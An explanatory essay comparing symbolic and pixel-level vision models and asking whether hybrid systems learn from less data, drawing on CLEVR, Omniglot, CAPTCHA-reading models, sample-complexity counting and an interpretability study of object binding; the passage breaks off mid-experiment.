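# Symbols and pixels in vision models, and whether hybrid systems learn from less data

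## What it means for a vision model to work on pixels or on symbols

A vision model is a computer program that takes an image and produces an output such as a label, a caption, the answer to a question, or a movement for a robot arm. Almost every such model today contains a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts using examples. Designers disagree about whether the network should map pixel values directly to the output or first turn the image into symbols (this is a cube, it is blue, it stands left of that sphere) that a conventional program then reasons over.

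People who favour the second design often say that it learns from far less data. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) presents the more cautious hypothesis that a smaller network and fewer examples might be enough if a designer writes some knowledge down explicitly, because the network then has less to learn. Critics reply that the saving is due to the hand-written knowledge, or that large networks learn the needed structure anyway.

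### One picture, two routes

A vision model might receive a picture of five coloured objects on a grey floor and the question "How many cubes are to the left of the red sphere?" The right answer is two.

A pixel-level model, also called an end-to-end model, takes a grid of numbers as input and has no stage designed to represent objects. An image 224 pixels on a side, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, contains 150,528 numbers. The Vision Transformer, a common design described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts the grid into square patches. Patches 16 pixels wide divide this image into a sequence of 196, and the network turns each patch into a feature vector, a list of numbers whose individual entries have no agreed meaning. Successive layers then mix information between the vectors.

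To answer a question, the model must also turn the words into vectors and combine them with what it has computed from the image. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested several models that do this, using an older kind of network instead of patches. One of them reduces the image to 2,048 numbers, joins these to a vector for the question, and passes the result to a final stage that gives a probability to each possible answer. If training has gone well, "2" gets the highest probability. The 2,048 numbers may well contain information about the red sphere, but nobody reserved any of them for it.

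The second route starts from the same grid of pixels. Here a neural network finds the objects, classifies each one and fills in a table:

| Object | Shape | Colour | Material | Size | Position (across, depth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cube | blue | rubber | large | 1.0, 4.0 |
| 2 | cube | green | metal | small | 2.5, 1.5 |
| 3 | cylinder | yellow | rubber | small | 3.5, 5.0 |
| 4 | sphere | red | metal | large | 5.0, 3.0 |
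| 5 | cube | red | rubber | small | 7.0, 2.0 |

Another network translates the question into a short program. Each step works on the result of the step before it, and the right-hand side shows what it returns for this table:

```
scene()                 -> {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}
filter_color(red)       -> {4, 5}
filter_shape(sphere)    -> {4}
unique()                -> 4
relate(left)            -> {1, 2, 3}
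filter_shape(cube)      -> {1, 2}
count()                 -> 2
```

The `unique` step checks that exactly one object remains and raises an error otherwise, since "the red sphere" makes no sense in a picture with two of them. The operations come from Johnson and colleagues and form a domain-specific language, a small set of operations for writing programs for one kind of task. The executor is the component that runs the program. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018), it is a collection of ordinary Python functions. A programmer defined what "count" and "left" mean before training began, and the executor learns nothing during training.

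A symbol is a discrete token, such as "cube" or "left of", that keeps its meaning across contexts and that rules can combine with other tokens. The same "cube" token appears in row 1, in row 5 and in the program, whereas the feature vectors for the two cubes will differ because of colour, light and angle. The table is a scene representation, a list of the objects in an image with their properties, positions and relations. The stage that holds it is the symbolic layer.

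Grounding means tying a symbol to the image regions it applies to. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025) grounds the word "orange" in the set of all orange objects in view, and "left" in the set of all pairs in which the first object is left of the second. In the block picture, "red" grounds to objects 4 and 5, and "left" to ten pairs.

In a hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system, neural networks produce the symbols and a program or logic engine reasons over them. Researchers use the term more loosely than this. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, complain that it has no clear definition and that authors apply it to methods with no structured symbolic part. They reserve it for neural networks joined to components such as solvers, logical rules or schemas of states and actions.

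The last term, compositional generalization, means handling new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model trained on red cubes and blue spheres should be able to recognize a blue cube the first time it sees one. The table can easily represent this new combination because shape and colour have separate columns, but the network that fills in those columns may not keep the two separate.

### A matter of degree

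The representations used in vision models fall on a scale from pixels to symbols. Raw pixels are at the bottom, followed by patches and then feature vectors. Above those are object slots, which are learned vectors that each stand for one object but are not discrete symbols. Scene tables come next, and programs that operate on them are at the top. Every working system starts from pixels, but systems differ in how far up the scale they go and how strictly they rely on the representation they reach.

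*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) compares seven question-answering systems on similar points, and hardly any two of them match on all of them. FiLM, a pixel-level model, keeps the image as a map of features and never writes the question out as a program. TbD turns the question into a program but doesn't turn the image into symbols. Its program steps pass along attention maps, which are weights over the image that are higher where the relevant object is. The system of Yi and colleagues uses symbols for both, with a program for the question and a table of definite entries for the image.

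Their own system, the Concept Learner, does not go quite that far. It has a list of objects and a program, but where the table above has the entry "cube", it compares a vector for the object's shape with a learned vector for "cube" and turns the similarity into a probability. A filter for cubes on the block picture would return something like 0.98, 0.95, 0.03, 0.01, 0.97 instead of the set {1, 2, 5}. The system uses probabilities because training adjusts the network's numbers by small amounts in whichever direction improves the answer, and a hard yes or no doesn't show which direction that is. Mao, Gan and colleagues call their executor "quasi-symbolic", which seems fair.

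Pixel-level models also use symbols. A vision-language model (a large network trained on images and text) takes questions in words and answers in words. If it first lists the objects it has found, it has produced a rough scene table, though no executor enforces the rules. *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (Sarkar, Yu and Idris, 2025) treats symbolic reasoning as a way of representing a problem, whereas it is usually listed beside relational, temporal and causal reasoning as though it were another kind of problem. Counting the cubes left of a sphere is a relational task whether a model works on pixels or on symbols.

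Converting pixels to symbols discards information. Yi and colleagues report that their scene table takes less than 100 bytes per image, while the feature maps or images that rival systems store take at least 20,000. The table is enough for questions about shapes and colours, but it doesn't record shadows, so the executor, which can't go back to the image, can't determine which block casts the longest one. Nor can it correct mistakes in the table. When Yi and colleagues moved their system to scenes from the game Minecraft, they traced most of its wrong answers to objects that were largely hidden behind others.

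### From line drawings to learned features and back

The symbolic approach is the older one. *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids* (Roberts, 1963) established it, and *How to See a Simple World* (Mackworth, 1975) describes Roberts's program in detail. The program reduced a photograph to a line drawing, then tried to match the lines to views of three stored models, a cube, a wedge and a hexagonal prism, which it could stretch, rotate and join together. A successful match gave the three-dimensional position of every object. Guzman-Arenas (1968) wrote a program called SEE to divide a scene into separate bodies by examining the corners where lines meet. For instance, three lines meeting in a fork suggested that the three surfaces around it belonged to one body.

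Mackworth's review describes several failures in vision programs. Roberts's program failed completely on a wedge resting on a block. SEE kept acquiring special rules to handle counter-examples, which Mackworth took as a sign of a basic flaw. Roberts's method for finding lines in a photograph was also usually too weak to produce the complete drawing that the reasoning stage required. Programmers had a fairly good idea of how to use symbols but a poor idea of how to extract them from pixels.

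David Marr, at MIT, worked on that gap. His *Representing Visual Information* (1977) defined vision as "the construction of efficient symbolic descriptions from images of the world" and proposed three stages. The primal sketch records where brightness changes and how those places are arranged. The 2½-D sketch gives the depth and orientation of visible surfaces from the viewer's position, and the 3-D model describes the object's shape. In *On the Purpose of Low-level Vision*, Marr argued that later processes should have access only to the symbolic description and never to the original brightness values, which is about as strict a symbolic layer as anyone has proposed. But the symbols of the primal sketch are blobs and short edge segments, each with a position and a contrast, which are far below "cube" on the scale.

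In 2012 a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across an image, won the annual contest on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, by a wide margin. Researchers had spent decades designing features by hand, but within a few years most of them let networks learn the features instead. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues went further with the Vision Transformer, showing that a network could also drop the convolutions and work directly on a sequence of image patches, provided it first trained on a large amount of data.

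Researchers returned to hybrids from about 2016, using learned networks for the part Roberts could not solve. Jacob Andreas and colleagues built a custom network for each question from small reusable modules, following the structure of the sentence. Yi and colleagues brought back the full table and executor in 2018. *Hybrid primal sketch*, by Forbus, Chen and colleagues, explicitly returned to Marr in 2025. In their system, deep networks find and label regions, and a symbolic program built for understanding sketches works out the shapes and relations. Symbolic methods are also used with the largest models. Marra and colleagues note that developers already connect language models to solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers, both in training and in use. Most of that work involves text and formulas, so it does not settle whether a vision model should first convert an image into a table of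 objects.

### CLEVR, the blocks world of the 2010s

Much of the evidence on whether hybrid systems learn from less data comes from one benchmark, CLEVR, which Johnson and colleagues released at the end of 2016. Its objects come in three shapes (cube, sphere, cylinder), eight colours, two materials (shiny metal and matte rubber) and two sizes, which makes 96 possible kinds. A program places between three and ten randomly chosen objects on a plane and renders the picture. The dataset has 100,000 images, 70,000 of them for training, and just under a million questions.

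A program writes the questions too. Johnson and colleagues defined 90 question families, each with a program template and about four ways of phrasing it in English. The software fills in the blanks, runs the program on the true scene to get the answer, and discards questions that are ambiguous or contain redundant clues. It also balances the answers so that a model cannot score well by guessing, for example, that most things are grey. A fixed rule based on the camera's direction defines "left", because everyday use of the word proved too imprecise.

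Software generated CLEVR's images and questions, so each image comes with its true scene table and each question with its true program. This makes CLEVR an excellent diagnostic tool, but it also suits hybrids, whose executors run the same sort of program that generated the questions. Johnson and colleagues warned that a hand-crafted system with knowledge of the CLEVR world might do well on it and fail in real settings. Delvecchio and colleagues, who gathered 172 papers from 2017 to 2024 for their survey, found that new methods were often tested on synthetic tasks tailored to them, and declined to draw comparisons from such tests. A hybrid's high CLEVR score is therefore weak evidence about how it would perform on photographs, but better evidence about narrower matters, such as how many examples a system needs when its built-in operations suit the task.

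CLEVR also has a version that tests compositional generalization. In condition A, every cube is grey, blue, brown or yellow and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. Condition B swaps the two palettes, and spheres come in all eight colours in both. Johnson and colleagues trained their models on A and tested them on B. On questions about the colour of a cube or cylinder, the accuracy of their best model, a pixel-level one with an attention mechanism, fell from 85% to 51%. The models' accuracy stayed about the same for spheres, whose colours had not changed. The models had apparently learned from the training images that cubes are not red.

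### Three ways to count data

Data efficiency is the accuracy a system reaches for a given amount of data, and "amount of data" can mean at least three things.

A system's training data can be counted in three ways. The most obvious is to count task examples, meaning the images, questions and answers the system trained on. A second count covers labels of every kind, including object outlines, the names of objects' properties, and programs written out for questions. The third covers pretraining data, which a component learned from before anyone applied it to the task. This data is easy to forget because somebody else usually did the pretraining. The pixel-level models that Johnson and colleagues tested in 2016 took their image features from a network already trained on ImageNet, and the Concept Learner used ImageNet pretraining as well. Recent components have been trained on far more data.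 Forbus and colleagues mention Segment Anything, a model from Meta that divides photographs into regions and that learned from over a billion outlines on 11 million images. A hybrid that uses it may need no outlines of its own, so whether the hybrid learns from less data depends on whether those billion outlines are counted.

How much data the system of Yi and colleagues needs depends on what is counted. It answers 99.8% of CLEVR questions correctly after training on 270 written-out programs, three from each question family, while several competing models used all 700,000, about 2,600 times as many. But that run also used all of the roughly 700,000 question-answer pairs in the training set, so it did not reduce the number of task examples. In another run, 9,000 pairs were enough for the same accuracy, but each pair came with its program.

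The network that fills in the table was trained on 4,000 extra images in which every object was labelled with its outline, shape, colour, material, size and position in three dimensions. At three to ten objects per image, that is between 12,000 and 40,000 fully described objects. MAC, a competing model that works on pixels, used no such descriptions and no programs, and scored 98.9%. Yi and colleagues got their outlines automatically from the rendering software, but a person would have to draw them for photographs.

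## Why a symbolic layer should need less data

The case for symbols comes largely from research on human thought. People can recognize a new kind of object after seeing it once, and they have little trouble with familiar things in unfamiliar arrangements. Advocates explain both abilities by saying that people think in parts that they can reuse. Applied to vision models, the argument runs roughly like this:

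1. The scenes and questions in a task combine a small number of properties, relations and operations in a very large number of ways.
2. A system with a separate symbol for each part can learn that part from any example that contains it, then use it in combinations it has never met.
3. A rule written with variables covers everything that fits the variables, so the system doesn't need examples of each case.
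4. A small vocabulary can express only a limited number of rules, so fewer examples are enough to eliminate the wrong ones.
5. The vocabulary can express the right rule.

If all of this holds, the system should reach a given accuracy with fewer task examples than a pixel-level model, which must learn both the parts and the rule that connects them.

### Parts that keep their meaning

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, made the best-known argument for reusable parts. They were arguing against connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units with no structured symbols. They pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English by memorizing a phrase book might understand only one of them, because a person can learn one line without learning the rest. Fodor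 and Pylyshyn used the term systematicity for the way the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Their explanation is that the two thoughts about John and the girl contain the same parts, and that each part contributes the same meaning to both.

Fodor and Pylyshyn expected perception to be systematic too. An animal without systematicity might learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, yet be unable to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They admitted that whether animals are like this is an empirical question, but they were willing to bet that few are. The drop in pixel-level models' accuracy on CLEVR's swapped palettes showed that these models sometimes lack systematicity.

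Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument has a consequence for training data, though they were not writing about it. Ten names and five verbs make 500 sentences of the form "John loves Mary", counting sentences like "John loves John". An eleventh name adds another 105. A speaker who knows the structure can form all of them after learning one word, while the phrase-book learner has to memorize 105 more lines.

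The argument leaves open how a mind or a network acquires its parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that one can build a symbol system out of network units. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) presents the result as a dilemma for connectionists. Either their networks fail to explain systematicity, or they explain it by implementing a language of thought and so offer no alternative to one. That is a problem for a theory of the mind, but an engineer may be happy with a network that has learned to work like a symbol system. The engineer cares about how much data the network used to learn this.

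Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, emphasizes variables more. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, he uses the equation x = y + 2. Giving y a value such as 5 is called binding, and adding 2 to that value is an operation. The equation works for every number, including numbers the learner never saw. Marcus calls this "free generalization of universals". He contrasts it with multilayer perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, which needed large samples to approximate such a relationship.

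A simple example from CLEVR is the rule that two objects have the same colour. Written with variables, the rule is `colour(x) = colour(y)`, which holds for any number of colours. A learner that treats every pair of colours as a separate case must learn all 64 ordered pairs of CLEVR's eight colours. If orange objects then appear, it has no basis for judging whether two of them match.

Marcus would leave perception to neural networks and give symbols a large role in abstract reasoning. "Symbols won't cut it on their own, and deep learning won't either," he writes. Parts of the essay are out of date, notably the remark that deep learning had made little progress in reasoning and language. The point about sample size is separate from that remark, but evidence from early perceptrons doesn't show that current networks have the same difficulty.

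Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that reusable parts reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Their example is an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle with a platform between the wheels and a post that holds the handlebars. A person who sees one can tell what else counts as one, because they already know the parts from cars, scooters and motorcycles. The paper calls this building of new concepts from old parts compositionality. Lake and colleagues also want machines to have causal models of how things come about, and to learn to learn, so that earlier tasks speed up later ones. They write that when a learner's conclusions go far beyond its data, strong prior knowledge "must be making up the difference". This applies to every system in this dispute, including the pixel-level ones.

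Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025) use these ideas to design a framework in which each concept has a neural part, such as a vector, that grounds it in images or movements, and a short program that fixes how it combines with other concepts. An action such as "put left of" also has a condition that must hold beforehand (the robot is holding the object) and another that must hold afterwards. The framework splits "push the orange cylinder" into three concepts, so the system can learn "orange" from images and "push" from robot recordings, without any example of a robot pushing an orange cylinder. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten actions make 1,000 commands of this form from only 30 concepts.

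Jacob Andreas, whose modular networks were among the first of the recent hybrids, drew a similar lesson from the group's earlier work on CLEVR. He told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences in 2019 that the trick was "to add more symbolic structure" and to give the networks objects and properties instead of raw images.

### Counting the examples

Learning theory can quantify the claim that a learner with a small vocabulary needs fewer examples. Suppose a teacher picks a yes/no rule about CLEVR objects, such as "metal cube", and shows a learner randomly chosen objects with the right answer for each. The learner starts with a finite set of candidate rules, H, discards every rule that disagrees with an answer, and picks any rule that remains.

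Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of objects. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any bad rule survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

```
m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε
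```

The 96 kinds of CLEVR object are combinations of only 15 property values: 3 shapes, 8 colours, 2 materials and 2 sizes. If any combination of yes and no across the 96 kinds might be the rule, H has 2^96 members. A learner that considers only rules which fix each property or ignore it has 4 × 9 × 3 × 3 = 324 candidates, since each property offers its values plus "any". With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so that the learner has at least a 95% chance of being no more than 10% wrong, the formula gives:

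| What the learner may consider | Number of rules | Sufficient examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any yes/no answer for each of the 96 kinds | 2^96 | 696 |
| A list of allowed values for each property | 2^15 | 134 |
| One value or "any" for each property | 324 | 88 |

The middle row allows rules such as "red or blue cubes", which the last row can't express, and it costs only 46 more examples.

All three learners work with symbols, but a system that received the 96 kinds as 96 unrelated tokens would still be in the top row. The data saving comes from splitting the kinds into properties and limiting how a rule may combine those properties, so a symbolic layer with a badly organized vocabulary would save no data.

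The gap widens quickly as the number of properties grows. Ten further properties with two values each would multiply the number of kinds by 1,024, to 98,304, and an arbitrary rule over them would need about 681,000 examples by the same formula. A rule that fixes or ignores each property would need 198. The argument's greatest strength is that each irrelevant property adds only about 11 examples for the structured learner, so its designer can include many properties that may turn out not to matter.

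The example assumes that the learner can already recognise a large red metal cube without error. Training that ability also takes labels, which the table does not include. Splitting the kinds into properties may help with that training too. A set of 96 images, each showing a single object of a different kind, has only one example of each kind, but 12 of each colour, 32 of each shape, and 48 of each material and each size.

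It also assumes that the true rule is among the 324. The numbers of examples are sufficient, but a learner may need fewer. If all kinds are equally common and the teacher picks one of the 2^96 rules at random, a learner can only guess about kinds it hasn't seen. Its average error after m examples is ½(95/96)^m, which falls to 10% after about 154 examples, far fewer than 696. A 10% error allowance is also easy to meet when the rule picks out rare objects. Red cubes make up 4 of the 96 kinds, so a learner that always answered "no" would be wrong only 4% of the time.

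For the same reason, the formula can't show that pixel-level models need more data. A network with ten million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can represent at most 2^320,000,000 different rules, so by the formula it would need about 2.2 billion examples. Yet larger networks have learned to classify photographs from ImageNet's million or so labelled images. Training evidently favours some rules over others in ways that a count of the possible rules doesn't capture.

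### New characters from a single drawing

In an early demonstration, *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) collected 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems into a dataset they named Omniglot, recording both the images and the pen movements that produced them. Their model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents a character as a small program for drawing it.

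To make up a character, BPL first chooses how many strokes it has and how many shorter movements each stroke contains. It takes those movements from a learned library, with each choice depending on the one before. Then it chooses how each stroke relates to earlier ones: a stroke may begin independently, at the start or end of another stroke, or somewhere along it. To produce an actual drawing, BPL runs this program with small variations in the movements, warps the result a little and turns it into black and white pixels. For a character ψ, drawings θ₁ to θ_M and their images I₁ to I_M, the probability of the whole is

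```
P(ψ) × ∏ P(I_m | θ_m) P(θ_m | ψ)      (product over m = 1 ... M)
```

BPL recognizes characters by running the process backwards. Given one image of a new character, it searches for programs that could plausibly have drawn the image and keeps the best few. It then adjusts them to fit each candidate image and chooses the candidate they fit best. BPL's strokes and relations function as symbols, but it isn't a hybrid system because it contains no neural network.

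In the main test, a person or model was given one image of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. Guessing would give an error rate of 95%. The error rate was 4.5% for people, 3.3% for BPL and 13.5% for a convolutional network. A Siamese network, which is trained to judge whether two images show the same thing, had an error rate of 8.0% with extra, artificially varied training data. Lake and colleagues also tested a version of BPL that could use only one stroke per character. Its error rate was 14.0%, close to the convolutional network's, which suggests that much of BPL's advantage came from composing characters from strokes.

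The "one shot" in one-shot learning is the single example of the new character. Before the test, BPL had already trained on 964 other characters from 30 alphabets, including the recorded pen movements. The networks trained on the images alone, a difference *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (2017) points out when comparing its own network with BPL. The more telling experiment cut the training set to five alphabets, around 150 characters. BPL's error rate rose by only about one percentage point, while the convolutional network's rose from 13.5% to over 22%.

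Neural networks have since improved much on this task, mostly with more training data. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) collected the results and ran some of the missing tests in *The Omniglot challenge*. A prototypical network, which turns images into vectors and picks the nearest match, is trained on many randomly generated one-shot problems. An attentive recurrent comparator (ARC) alternates between two images before classifying them as a match or not. Where the table below gives two figures, they are for different sets of five alphabets.

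| Error rate on the 20-character test | 5 alphabets | 30 alphabets | 30 alphabets plus rotated copies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BPL | 4.3%, 4.0% | 3.3% | – |
| Convolutional network | 24.0%, 22.3% | 13.5% | – |
| Prototypical network | 30.8%, 29.3% | 13.7% | 6.0% |
| ARC | – | – | 1.5% |

The last column comes from augmentation. Software rotates every background character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats each result as a new character, which turns 964 characters into 3,856. ARC, whose training images were also randomly stretched and shifted, made fewer errors than either BPL or people. Lake and colleagues object that nobody learns to read from so many alphabets. Their objection is fair for a model of human learning but weaker for an engineering method, since the rotated copies needed no extra labelling. The method did need some knowledge, because someone decided that a character turned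 on its side counts as a different character and a slightly stretched one counts as the same.

BPL held the record for results without augmentation for six years. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) names BPL as the record holder on this test and adds that most published work used an easier version with characters from different alphabets.

BPL is close to the best case for the argument. People draw characters with pen strokes, so a vocabulary of strokes fits them almost perfectly. Lake and colleagues acknowledged that they had "prewired" this causal structure. They also listed features that people see in characters but BPL doesn't represent, such as symmetry, parallel lines and the optional bar across a 7.

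### Distorted letters

CAPTCHAs are pictures of distorted, overlapping letters that websites ask visitors to read to keep out automated programs. *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (George et al., 2017) described the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), a system that could read them. George and colleagues developed RCN at Vicarious, a company that contrasted the system's built-in "scaffolding" with the usual practice of learning from scratch.

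RCN has built-in assumptions about how images are formed. It treats an object's outline separately from its surface, and the object separately from its background, so it can recognize the outline of an A whether the letter is black or striped. It builds outlines from smaller pieces and passes messages between them to find an explanation that fits the whole image. This lets it separate overlapping letters and identify them in the same process.

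HotHardware's *AI Inspired By Human Visual Cortex Demolishes Annoying CAPTCHA Prompts* reports that RCN solved 67% of Google's reCAPTCHA pictures after five training examples per character, whereas comparable neural networks needed 50,000 times as many. A CAPTCHA is useless as a defence once a program can solve more than 1% of its challenges. Live Science's *Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in Minutes* puts RCN's success rate at about 57% to 67% across four CAPTCHA systems, and up to 90% when the researchers tuned it to one style. George and colleagues report that RCN also outperformed deep networks at reading text in photographs, using 300 times less training data.

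*Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017), published some months before RCN, described another way around the shortage of examples, which was to train neural networks on CAPTCHAs generated by software. The networks were fast and very accurate on the styles the software imitated, but they were brittle, and the remedy was to improve the software. They used vastly more task examples than RCN, but the software supplied the labels along with the pictures. The software contained the knowledge of how letters get bent and overlaid, whereas George and colleagues built theirs into the model.

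On the Omniglot test with 30 alphabets and no augmentation, RCN had an error rate of 7.3%, higher than BPL's but about half the prototypical network's. RCN has no scene table, program or executor, so its results are better evidence for built-in structure in general than for symbols.

### What the vocabulary costs

The counting example fails if the smaller set doesn't contain the true rule. Suppose the teacher's rule is "cube or metal", which none of the 324 rules can express. The closest is "metal", which wrongly excludes the 16 kinds of rubber cube. If all 96 kinds are equally common, the structured learner will be wrong on at least one object in six, no matter how many examples it sees, while the learner with no structure will eventually learn the rule.

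A missing property does more damage. If the teacher has scratched half the objects at random and the rule is "scratched", even the learner with 2^96 rules can do no better than guess from a table with no column for scratches. A pixel-level model could still learn the rule, because the scratches are in the image. A designer can guard against this by adding columns, which by the formula require few additional examples. But the designer has to think of each property first, and each column needs a network that can recognize it.

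The vocabulary is also information that someone had to supply. Identifying one rule among 2^96 takes 96 bits, and identifying one among 324 takes a little over 8. Telling the learner that the rule is one of the 324 therefore supplies nearly 88 bits, while a yes/no answer to a training example supplies at most one. Counts of task examples, labels or pretraining data don't include this information. In this example, the critics are right that hybrids' savings in data come from hand-built knowledge.

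Advocates mostly accept this but deny that it is an objection. Lake, Ullman and colleagues quote a reviewer who thought it unfair to compare people with networks, because people come to a new task with years of related experience. They agreed that people "never start completely from scratch". They think researchers should ask what form prior knowledge should take and how a machine could acquire it. A designer who defines "left of" once can use it in every later task that involves positions, so the effort per task falls. This is a good reply for colours, shapes and positions, but it is less convincing for an executor whose operations match the questions of a single benchmark, because no second task reuses the work.

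BPL's creators also regarded its built-in structure as provisional and thought a better system might learn the causal structure of handwriting for itself. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a later step by Feinman and Lake, who combined drawing programs with neural networks.

Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu concede that their approach requires a domain-specific language and a set of concepts that someone has to define in advance. They describe three ways to loosen this restriction. A system can start from a few rules of grammar and turn words into concepts as it meets them. For instance, if "orange" appears as an adjective, it probably names a property of objects, and the system can then learn which one. It can also form new concepts from experience, for example by combining old ones into reusable programs. Or a large language model can translate each question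 into a program and invent whatever concept names it needs, and the system then learns to ground them.

The first two methods still need a starting set of grammar rules or basic concepts, though a much smaller one than a full vocabulary. A language model removes most of the manual work, but it learned which concepts people use from an enormous amount of text. A hybrid that relies on one therefore needs less data partly because of that pretraining.

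## Why general-purpose networks may not need built-in symbols

People who prefer to train networks on pixels usually accept that learning from few examples takes some prior structure, but they doubt that a person has to write it down. They point to the record of hand-built systems, and to evidence that large networks develop something like symbols without being designed to.

### The bitter lesson

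Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed seventy years of AI research in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers build what they know into a system, which helps at first, but then progress stalls and a simpler method with much more computation overtakes it. Chess programs built around human knowledge of the game lost to programs that searched deeply, and speech recognizers built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical ones. In vision, networks with little built in beyond convolution replaced edge detectors, hand-designed features and the tube-like parts that Marr had wanted to build 3-D models from.

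Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. A method that becomes more accurate with more computation therefore keeps improving, while a hand-written executor improves only when somebody rewrites it.

The Vision Transformer is a fairly clean test, because it removes one piece of built-in structure, the convolution. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained it on subsets of a private Google collection of about 300 million labelled photographs, alongside a convolutional network that needed a similar amount of computation. The convolutional network did much better with 9 million images, but the transformer did better with 90 million or more.

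This result supports both sides. Convolution assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Building in this assumption made up for a lack of training data, but it became a handicap once the dataset was large enough. Convolutional networks still did better with 9 million labelled images, which is more than most projects will ever have. The bitter lesson concerns which methods do best eventually, as data and computation grow together, so it is compatible with the claim that built-in structure reduces the need for data when data is scarce.

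One good argument for pixel-based networks is that a hospital with 200 scans can start from a pretrained model instead of training one from scratch.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere, since people had designed the convolution and had collected and labelled the huge datasets. His argument is somewhat weaker now because newer networks drop the convolution and many learn without labels. But people still choose the data, and that choice matters a lot.

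### A world without a fixed vocabulary

Brooks disagreed with Sutton, but almost thirty years earlier he had made one of the best arguments against symbols. *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) discusses a program that knows that a person can sit on a chair. Real chairs vary in size, shape, material and softness, and some have no back. Brooks argued that once a researcher has reduced the scene to "person" and "chair", the hard part is over and the program has little left to do but search.

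CLEVR's objects can be described with only 15 property values. For *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), annotators described about 108,000 photographs in their own words and used roughly 34,000 different names for objects. Many of these names are rare or overlap, so a designer could use fewer, but would have to decide which distinctions to lose. Other distinctions have no name, such as the exact way a shirt is crumpled, which a robot has to respond to when folding it.

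CLIP, a network that Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2021, avoids the choice by learning to match images with their captions. It trained on 400 million pairs from the internet. It could then classify ImageNet's photographs about as accurately as an older network trained on all 1.28 million labelled examples, none of which CLIP had used. CLIP therefore needed less data if only task labels count, but over 300 times as many pictures if pretraining data is included.

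CLIP does learn from symbols, since its training captions are made of words, but nobody has to fix a list of them in advance. A hybrid that uses a language model to generate its concept names has some of the same flexibility, and many tasks, such as reading a chessboard or a circuit diagram, already come with a small vocabulary. The argument against built-in symbols is therefore strongest for open-ended tasks, where hybrids have also helped least.

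### Positions that work like symbols

A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. To tell the two pictures apart, a system must record which colour goes with which shape. Psychologists call this the binding problem. A scene table solves it by putting "red" and "square" in the same row. A vision-language model has no such table, so it was unclear how it keeps track of these pairings.

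Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked for the answer inside Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between the vectors for image patches and words. A head computes a query for the vector receiving information, and a key and a value for each vector that might supply it. The head then copies mostly the values whose keys match the query.

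The model received an image of six objects and a caption describing five of them, and had to complete the caption by describing the sixth. The team examined the vector at the last word before the answer. Around layers 19 and 20, that vector mainly reflected where the sixth object was. From about layer 23, it reflected the object's colour and shape. The model seemed to compute the object's position first and then use it to look up what was there.

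A pattern like this could be a by-product, so Assouel and colleagues tested it by changing the model's internal activations. Suppose an image has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption has already mentioned the red square. The correct next word is "blue". In a second image, the objects are swapped, so the blue circle is on the left. The team ran the model on the second image, recorded the output of individual attention heads at the last word, and copied it into the run on the first image. Copying the output of a head that carries "blue" should change nothing, because the answer is "blue" for both images. Copying the output of a head that carries "left" should push the model towards "red", the colour on the left of the first image.

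Heads in layers 18 to 21 did the latter. In another experiment, the objects stayed in place but the blue circle became, say, a green triangle. Heads in layers 21 to 27 pushed the answer towards the new colour, as expected if they fetch an object's features.

The most striking intervention changed the addresses and left the objects alone. For each pair of positions in a two-by-two grid, the team averaged the difference between the keys at one position and the keys at the other over many images. They then added this difference to the keys of one object and subtracted it from the keys of the other:

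```
K'_A = K_A + D        K'_B = K_B − D        D = average of (key at B − key at A)
```

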